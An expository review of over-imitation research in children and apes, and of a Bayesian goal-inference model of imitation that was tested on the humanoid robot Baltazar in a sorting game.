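Tools may encourage the same mistake. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* notes that experiments with high copying rates have often used a single tool for both the useless and the useful action, as Horner and Whiten did with their stick. Children copied less in one experiment where the adult used two tools, circling a bottle with a string and then fishing out the reward with a bent pipe cleaner. *The interaction of social and perceivable causal factors in shaping 'over-imitation'* (Burdett, McGuigan and colleagues, 2018) found that children aged 4 to 7 copied more when the box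 was opaque, so children make some use of what they can see.

But a false belief can't be the whole explanation. Hoehl and colleagues describe experiments by Mark Nielsen and others in which the adult performed the useless action after the reward was out. Children still copied it, though they can hardly have thought it had released the reward. In an experiment by Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton with simple, familiar objects, over-imitation increased between the ages of 5 and 8, and the children who copied an irrelevant action were more likely to call it silly afterwards.

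In 2011, Ben Kenward, the psychologist who co-authored the 2009 model, worked with Karlsson and Persson on a study that showed preschoolers how to get a reward and asked what they were going to do and why. Most said they would do both the necessary and the unnecessary action. They could explain the necessary one, but many of the 5-year-olds did not know why they would do the other. If they had held a firm false belief about that action, they should have been able to give it as a reason. Hoehl and colleagues report that Kenward's team acknowledged that children may hold beliefs they cannot put into words.

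### Company and rules

Children may copy unnecessary actions to get on with the person who showed them. In an experiment by Nielsen and Blank, which Hoehl and colleagues also describe, children watched two adults open the same container, only one of whom added unnecessary actions. One adult then left, and the other handed over the container. Children included the unnecessary actions only if the adult who had performed them stayed. They had seen the shorter method in both cases, so ignorance of it doesn't explain the difference.

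λI can express such a motive, but one λI is not enough. The child has seen two people with two different goals and takes up the goal of whoever is still there. The model would need a weight for each demonstrator, and something to raise and lower those weights as people come and go.

Hoehl and colleagues had earlier tested 5-year-olds who were alone during their turn. The children over-imitated after a first adult's demonstration, then watched a second adult use only the necessary action. They dropped the extra steps if the second adult had been communicative but kept them if not. The order of the demonstrations also matters. When Schleihauf and colleagues showed 5-year-olds the efficient method first and then a demonstration with unnecessary steps, the group performed those steps no more often than children who had seen no demonstration. A modeller could describe each of these results by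 choosing λI afterwards.

Lopes and colleagues expected urgency to shift the weights too, and they cite the work of Lyons's group, which they date to 2005, for a finding that urgency reduces over-imitation. Hoehl and colleagues' account of the 2007 paper points the other way. Children in that work went on copying under time pressure, and also in a moment of privacy after the experiment had officially ended. (McGuigan and Robertson later found that children became efficient once the experiment was over, so this is unsettled.)

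A third possibility is that children think the demonstration shows how the task is supposed to be done. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2015) note that the rival explanations mostly make the same predictions about whether a child will copy, but different ones about what the child expects of other people. On the normative view, a child who has learned a rule will think that everybody ought to follow it and that anyone who doesn't has made a mistake (Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy, 2018). Kenward (2012), in *Over-imitating preschoolers believe unnecessary actions are normative and enforce their performance*, found that children insist on the unnecessary action when it is somebody else's turn.

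No value of λI produces this behaviour, because the weight affects only what the learner does and the model cannot represent what other people should do. Adding a score for conforming to a rule would push the learner towards the upper hole, just as λI does, but to make the learner correct somebody else, the modeller would have to let it score that person's actions as well. So one of the model's authors has produced some of the best evidence that the high λI for children stands in for something the model lacks.

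### Other apes, other cultures and younger children

Later comparisons support the difference between the species. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (2021) reports that chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans all drop actions they recognise as irrelevant, and that nobody has found over-imitation in a non-human primate. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, Whiten and colleagues (2016) found high rates of over-imitation in human adults as well as children. The participants did not know they were in an experiment, so the behaviour is hard to dismiss as an attempt to please a researcher.

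Researchers have also found over-imitation in several cultures, though at different rates. *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* (2017) found that boys copied irrelevant actions more than girls did across the cultures studied. If λI is a trait of the species, it must still vary a good deal among its members.

Age differences are harder for the model to explain. Neuroscience News' *Overimitation May Not Signal Social Bonding in Toddlers Just Yet* describes a study in which toddlers aged 16 to 21 months rarely over-imitated, although they did copy intended actions and could reproduce actions from memory. Yet infants of 14 months will touch a lamp with their heads, and in the model this depends on the same λI that makes a 4-year-old use the upper hole. A child with enough λI to copy the lamp action should therefore have enough to copy the useless step in opening the box. By the scores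 above, that step should be easier to copy, because it adds only a short delay, whereas copying in the lamp simulation also has to overcome the learner's preference for using a hand.

### What could set the weights

Lopes and colleagues leave the choice of weights open. Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty (2019), in *Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning*, tested one possible rule, that people rely on whichever strategy has been predicting better. They scanned the brains of two groups of 30 people as they learned to play slot machines by watching another player.

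Each of the three machines paid out green, red and blue tokens in proportions that everyone could see. Only one colour was worth money at any time, and it changed without warning. Only the other player knew which colour it was. Participants watched this player on two thirds of the trials and played on the rest. One machine was unavailable on each trial, and it could be a different one when the participant's turn came. Someone who repeated the player's recent choices would therefore often pick a different machine from someone who had worked out which colour the player wanted.

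Charpentier and colleagues call repeating the choices "imitation" and working out the colour "emulation". This nearly reverses the usage of Lopes and colleagues, for whom inferring a goal belongs to imitation and repeating an action without one is mimicry. The version in *Neuron*, *A Neuro-computational Account of Arbitration between Choice Imitation and Goal Emulation* (2020), has clearer names in its title. Usage still varies, and *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* (2026) uses "emulation" for learning from the rewards that others receive.

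The experimenters made each strategy harder in turn. In volatile blocks of trials the valuable colour changed five times instead of once, so the player's past choices were a poor guide. In uncertain blocks the machines' proportions were more even (50, 30 and 20% instead of 75, 20 and 5%), which made it harder to judge which machine was best for a given colour. Charpentier and colleagues then compared nine models, testing each on people whose data they had not used to fit it. These are the best of each main type:

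| Model | Choices predicted, first group | Choices predicted, second group |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the player's choices | 71.3% | 71.6% |
| Infers the valuable colour | 68.3% | 67.9% |
| Shifts towards the more reliable strategy | 76.5% | 74.9% |

They registered the models and the analysis before testing the second group. In the shifting model, the average weight on inferring the colour was 0.60 in volatile blocks with clear proportions and 0.47 in stable blocks with more even proportions. In the second group, the figures were 0.55 and 0.43.

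Those weights are weak evidence that people shift between strategies, because the model that produced them shifts by design. Charpentier and colleagues provide stronger evidence by scoring the two simple strategies block by block. Inferring the colour predicted people's choices better wherever the proportions were clear, and repeating choices did better in the stable, uncertain blocks. But none of the nine models mixed the strategies in fixed shares, as the weighted sum of Lopes and colleagues does, so some of the shifting model's advantage may come from having both strategies rather than from shifting between them.

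In both groups, activity in three brain regions, including the temporoparietal junction, tracked how reliable goal inference was. A signal for the reliability of repeating choices appeared only in the first group. Gonzalez and Chang, in *Arbitrating Computational Models of Observational Learning*, welcome the replication but question whether the models will hold outside this task.

A rule based on reliability could still be useful for the 2009 model. For instance, when the adult's hands are full and two goals tie, the learner could lower λI because its inference is poor. But the rule would not explain how the children behave with the transparent box, where the short route is perfectly reliable. The people in the scanner could also earn money by wanting what the player wanted, whereas the child gets the same reward with or without the useless step.

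### Learning from an expert without inferring a goal

The learner might not need to infer a goal. Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, simulated learners that searched for rewards in a maze of 100 squares without inferring an expert's goals. The learners could watch the expert for ten rounds, then searched alone for ten more. Some were drawn towards the expert's location. Others added a bonus to the value of any action they saw the expert take, an idea from Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020), in *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*.

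Both methods beat learning alone while the expert was present. After the expert left, performance depended on whether the learner also built a map of the maze and planned with it. Learners that had followed the expert without a map got sharply worse, and did worse than similar learners that had never had an expert. Those that had followed the expert with a map kept improving, and ended up ahead of the learners that used the bonus. Both kinds of social learner also had maps closer to the expert's than that of a learner that had explored alone, because following the expert took them to the useful parts of the maze, where they learned from ordinary experience.

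In the 2009 model, by contrast, the learner has its map from the start and uses the demonstration to find a goal. Keßler and colleagues speculate that their result may be relevant to the difference between species, since copying irrelevant actions could be a better strategy for a learner that plans more. They did not simulate a learner that infers goals, or test people or apes.

Their bonus would nevertheless reproduce the main result with the transparent box. A large bonus for copying the adult's first action makes the learner use the upper hole first, as the children did, and a small one lets it go straight to the front, as the chimpanzees did. The bonus would fail with the lamp, because it gives the same reward for touching the panel with the head whether the adult's hands were free or full.

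## A robot that infers a sorting task from what objects allow

In the simulations of infants, children and chimpanzees, the modellers wrote the learner's world model by hand and told the learner which actions the demonstrator had taken. A robot that watches a person needs another source for both. The Lisbon group had a robot learn what its own actions do to objects, then used that knowledge to recognise a person's actions and to help build a world model. The robot could then apply the 2009 model's goal-inference method to a simple sorting game.

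### Learning what objects allow

The psychologist James Gibson used the word "affordance" for what an object allows a particular agent to do. A dog can sit on a sofa, for example, but can't grasp a cup. In *Modeling Affordances using Bayesian networks*, Montesano, Lopes and colleagues describe how Baltazar, a humanoid robot torso with a two-eyed head and one arm, learned affordances by experiment.

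In each of 250 trials, a person put a box or a ball in front of Baltazar, which picked at random whether to grasp, tap or touch it. The robot recorded the object's colour, shape and size before its hand blocked the view. It then recorded how fast the object and the hand moved, how far apart they were, and whether they stayed in contact, but it received no feedback on whether the action had succeeded.

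A program used these records to build a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows join the variables that affect one another and each variable has a table of probabilities. The program tried many diagrams and favoured those that best explained the trials. In the most probable diagrams, colour made no difference to what happened, while shape and size affected how an object moved.

The network calculates the probability of each effect from an object and an action. It can also calculate the probability of each action from an object and an effect, which is how Baltazar recognises what a person has done. Baltazar compares only what happened to the object, so it doesn't have to match the person's arm to its own.

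Montesano and colleagues tested recognition on the robot's own trials. The network identified the right action 98% of the time with the contact sensor and 85% without it. The difference came from boxes, which don't roll, so a tap on a box looks much like a touch. The 85% figure is the relevant one for imitation, since the robot can't feel what somebody else is touching.

### The same result with a different object

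The network is enough for a simple kind of emulation. *Affordances, development and imitation*, by Montesano, Lopes and colleagues, describes a game in which a person grasped a small blue box and the robot, Baltazar, had to produce the same effect with one of three objects. From its own experience, Baltazar estimated that a grasp would work with probability 0.88 on a large yellow ball, 0.92 on a small yellow ball and 0.52 on a small blue box. It grasped the small ball, even though the box was like the demonstrator's.

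The experimenters then changed the criterion to the chance of success multiplied by the probability that the object had the same shape as the demonstrator's, and the robot chose the box. If the robot is equally sure of each object's shape, the box scores higher than the small ball once that certainty exceeds about 64%.

The robot therefore chose a much less reliable grasp because the experimenters had decided that shape mattered. It could not infer from the demonstration whether the person cared about the box or only about picking something up. Montesano and colleagues said their next step was to learn the reward function from demonstrations.

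### The recycling game

Lopes, Melo and Montesano took that step in 2007 in *Affordance-based imitation learning in robots*. Two slots on a table, left and right, can each hold a large ball, a small ball, a box or nothing. Baltazar, the robot, has to put boxes in a container and tap small balls off the table. It can't handle large balls well, so it only has to touch them, and a person then takes them away. The 16 possible arrangements, plus one state for anything that goes wrong, make 17 states. The robot can grasp, tap or touch on either side, which gives it six actions.

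When a person acts, the robot observes the effect on the object and uses the network to infer which of its own actions would most probably have produced it. It records that action together with the state in which it occurred. It then uses Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to find the reward function that makes these state-action pairs most likely. Finally, it uses the reward function to work out its policy, which gives the best action in every state, including states it never saw in the demonstration.

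The last two steps need a model of the game's transition probabilities. The affordance network does not provide one directly, because it predicts speeds and distances and does not represent slots or containers. A person had to turn its predictions into a model of the game. Lopes and colleagues acknowledge this and leave automating it to future work, although they also write that "no supervision is conducted on any step of the learning process". They could have included the game's state in the network, but that would have tied the network to one task.

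The person's help matters a good deal here, because the transition model already contains the sorting rule. These are the only actions in it that clear an object from its slot:

| Object | Action that clears it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Large ball | Touch | 1.00 |
| Small ball | Tap | 0.64 |
| Box | Grasp | 0.55 |

Baltazar can pick up a small ball much more reliably than a box, yet in this model grasping a small ball never clears it from the table. Someone who knew the rules chose to make the model work this way. The robot therefore has little left to infer except that an empty table is desirable, and the model then determines which action to use on each object.

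### One missing action and one wrong one

After a correct demonstration, Baltazar recovered a correct policy. When two demonstrations showed different correct actions for the same state, it chose one of them.

Lopes and colleagues then gave the robot a faulty demonstration. Of the 15 arrangements with at least one object, the demonstration left out the one with only a large ball on the right. For the one with two large balls, it wrongly showed a grasp instead of a touch. The robot learned to touch the ball in both cases. A learner that had only memorised the action for each arrangement would have had no action for the missing one and would have repeated the mistake in the other.

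The robot, Baltazar, also misidentified 10–15% of the actions it watched people perform. Lopes and colleagues attribute this to the change of viewpoint, since Baltazar had learned by looking at its own arm. To test the effect of these errors, they ran the learning program on demonstrations with varying rates of misread actions, 100 times for each rate. Each run used 45 pairs of states and actions, taken from three correct policies. With up to 15% of the actions misread, the learned policy was wrong in about 1% of cases.

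Some of this robustness comes from repetition, since 45 pairs are enough to show each of the 15 arrangements three times. If misreadings are independent and spread evenly over the five other actions, a learner that inferred no goal and copied the action it had seen most often in each state would be wrong in nearly 5% of states. By this estimate, goal inference reduces the error to about 1% from about 5%, rather than from 15%.

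### Slips and habits

The 2009 paper cites this work as evidence that goal inference works despite accidental actions. Melo and colleagues had reported a less encouraging result six months earlier, in the paper presenting their unified framework. They simulated almost the same game, except that touching a large ball cleared the whole table, and compared two ways of learning an unknown task.

One learner kept only the final state of the demonstration and assigned a reward of +10 for reaching it and −1 for being anywhere else. The other inferred a reward function from the whole demonstration. Both did well after a correct demonstration. After a poor one, the final-state learner still had an optimal policy, but the goal-inferring learner chose a different action in 12 of the 16 states than it had after the correct demonstration.

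The final-state learner could learn the task easily because both demonstrations ended with an empty table, which was all the task required. It would have learned the same thing from any demonstration that ended that way, even one with poorly chosen steps. In the lamp experiment, a learner like this would use its hand to turn on the lamp.

Goal inference uses every step of a demonstration, so a mistake at any step can mislead it. Mistakes do more harm when they fit some other goal. Suppose again that an action scores 1 if it is the best one for a goal and 0 otherwise, with η = 2. Each step that fits one goal but not another then multiplies the odds of the first goal against the second by about 7.4. Occasional mistakes fit different goals, and a goal that fits one of them usually doesn't fit the rest of the demonstration, so the true goal remains the most probable.

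Suppose the demonstrator doesn't realise that the boxes can be lifted, and touches every box instead. The goal "clear the balls and leave the boxes" fits every step. After three boxes it is about 400 times as probable as the true goal, and further demonstrations by the same person increase the error. The calculation would be correct if the demonstrator knew how to get what they wanted, but here they don't.

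Melo and colleagues generated the poor demonstrations in their simulations by following a poor policy, which makes the same bad choice whenever the same state comes up, more like a habit than a slip. They also lowered the confidence parameter for the poor demonstration, but this weakens the evidence from good and bad choices alike, without identifying the bad ones.

The robot result is also difficult to apply to the 2009 model. In the recycling game, the learner has to dismiss an odd grasp as a mistake, but in the lamp experiment it has to treat an odd use of the head as deliberate. The demonstrator could have done something more ordinary in both cases, so the likelihood formula alone can't explain why the learner should treat them differently.

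The difference probably lies in the goals that each learner can consider. The robot's rewards depend only on states, so it cannot represent grasping a ball as a goal in itself. If its rewards could depend on actions, as the lamp simulation requires, "clear the table, but grasp when there are two large balls" would be a possible goal, and it would fit the faulty demonstration better than the true goal does. A uniform prior would not favor the true goal over this one. Lopes and colleagues have shown that goal inference can overlook a mistake and that it can recognize an odd action as deliberate, but they have not shown that it can do both with the same set of candidate goals.

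A learner that already knows the task is much less vulnerable. Melo and colleagues also tested learners that had the reward function from the start and used the demonstration only as a head start on 200 steps of trial and error. They classify these learners by what each one takes from the demonstration:

| What the learner uses | Melo and colleagues' name for it | Time with an empty table, good demonstration | Poor demonstration |
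|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Reinforcement learning alone | 34.6% | 32.4% |
| States | Emulation | 41.5% | 40.5% |
| States and actions | Stimulus enhancement | 41.5% | 37.5% |
| What each action leads to | Contextual learning | 41.5% | 39.0% |
| The same, with rewards | Contextual learning with response facilitation | 42.0% | 41.0% |

The learner in the top row saw no demonstration, so the gap of about two points between its scores must be due to chance. Two of the other four gaps between good and poor demonstrations are smaller, and a third is barely larger. The learner that started out by copying actions seems to have lost the most from poor demonstrations.

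### Did the robot mix its strategies?

In the 2009 paper, Lopes and colleagues predict that pure imitation and pure emulation will become harder to tell apart as tasks get longer. They support this with the 2007 robot experiments, in which they say the behaviour was "neither pure emulation nor pure imitation".

The robot results don't support the prediction in the way this implies, because Baltazar was not combining strategies when it learned the recycling game. The 2007 robot paper does not use the three weights. In the 2010 chapter, which reports the game again, Lopes and colleagues say they set the weights on baseline preferences and on the observed result to zero and "used only the imitation module".

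They may have meant that the behaviour looked mixed. A robot pursuing an inferred goal will repeat most of the demonstrated actions and depart from some, which an onlooker could take for a mixture. But this happens even with all the weight on λI, so it is not evidence of a weighted sum. The photographs in Melo and colleagues' paper show Baltazar after learning from the final state alone, which is emulation. So the group tried emulation and goal inference on the robot separately, and used the weighted sum only to model children and chimpanzees.

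### Two robots and objects that make a sound

In *Exploiting Social Partners in Robot Learning*, Cakmak, DePalma and colleagues (2010) cite both the 2007 framework and the 2009 model, but their aim was to find out which strategy helps a robot learn most, not to reproduce the behaviour of animals.

Their learner must learn which actions on which objects make a sound. The sound is its goal from the start, so it never infers one. Each strategy only changes what the learner focuses on after watching a partner. With stimulus enhancement, it favours objects like the one the partner used. With emulation, it does so only if there was a sound. With mimicking, it favours the partner's actions, and with imitation, it favours both the objects and the actions. Mimicking and imitation each have a blind version, which always follows the partner, and a goal-based version, which follows the partner only after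 a sound.

The simulation had 24 objects and 24 actions, and the learner could try 28 of the 576 combinations. Strategies that directed attention to objects helped most when few objects could make a sound, and mimicking helped most when few actions could. A learner that imitated found the sound-making combinations in all the environments, but it saw so few failures that it predicted sounds far too often, and its overall accuracy was low.

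The best strategy also depended on the partner's behaviour. If the partner had a different goal, the learner did better by following the partner only after a sound. If the partner taught one part of the task at a time, for example by showing the right action on a silent object, blind copying did better, because the goal-based learner ignored a useful lesson. A learner therefore has a practical reason to change its strategy. The 2009 model allows for such changes but doesn't explain them.

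Cakmak and colleagues tested only two of the strategies on physical robots, small humanoids called Jimmy and Jenny. Each figure below is the share of sound-making combinations that the learner predicted correctly, averaged over five runs of eight trials.

| Actions that make a sound | Objects that make a sound | Stimulus enhancement | Blind mimicking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
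| 50% | 25% | 86% | 60% |
| 3% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 3% | 25% | 20% | 100% |

As in the simulation, stimulus enhancement was nearly useless when the right action was rare. The experiment did little to test perception, because the partner robot sent the learner a message stating which object it had used, what it had done and whether there had been a sound. Baltazar had to work out the action from what it saw, which is harder.

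### What goal inference still needs

A robot that infers goals needs to know how the world works before it watches a demonstration. Melo and colleagues instead had the learner estimate the transition model from the demonstration itself. The learner then chose badly in about half the states, even though the demonstration was correct. In 2010, Lopes and colleagues knew of no work in which a robot learned about the world and learned by imitation at the same time. They also observed that the designer usually has to supply the background knowledge that social animals share.

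The goal must also be one that the learner can represent. Uchiyama (2026), in *From Theory of Mind to Theory of Environment*, makes this limit part of a typology of the ways in which people infer goals from what others do:

| | Known goals only | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Without imagining alternatives | Goal attribution | Action imitation |
| By imagining alternatives | Theory of mind | Theory of environment |

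Uchiyama groups inverse reinforcement learning with theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. Both search among goals the observer already knows. Someone who has never heard of a postal service can't work out why a person is pushing an envelope into a metal box, because the real purpose isn't among the goals they know. Uchiyama adds that inverse reinforcement learning scales poorly in complex environments.

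Action imitation avoids this problem by turning the observed action into a new goal. The 2009 model similarly allows an action to be a goal for its own sake, but only as one candidate on a fixed list. Uchiyama's own proposal is "theory of environment". When no known goal fits, the observer concludes that the world contains something it doesn't know about, and explores. Uchiyama does not test this hypothesis. If it is right, a child who copies a useless step in opening a box may be acting on a reasonable suspicion that there is more to the box than the child can see.

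Baltazar can't have such a suspicion because its transition model is fixed while it infers the goal. If a person's action in the recycling game made sense only because of a hidden compartment, the robot would still attribute to them whichever candidate goal fitted best.

The learner also needs a model of the demonstrator's mistakes. The confidence parameter provides a very simple one, which represents every poor choice as an independent slip and so can't represent a demonstrator who has misunderstood the task. The learner could allow for a misunderstanding, just as the simulated infant allows for the adult's occupied hands, but only if someone told it about the misunderstanding. In the 2010 chapter, Lopes and colleagues suggest including the robot's observation errors in the inference, so that the robot would give less weight to actions it might have misread.

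Lopes later worked on learners that choose which demonstrations to request, for example in the states where they are most uncertain. That can save the teacher time, but it wouldn't correct a mistake the teacher makes in every demonstration.
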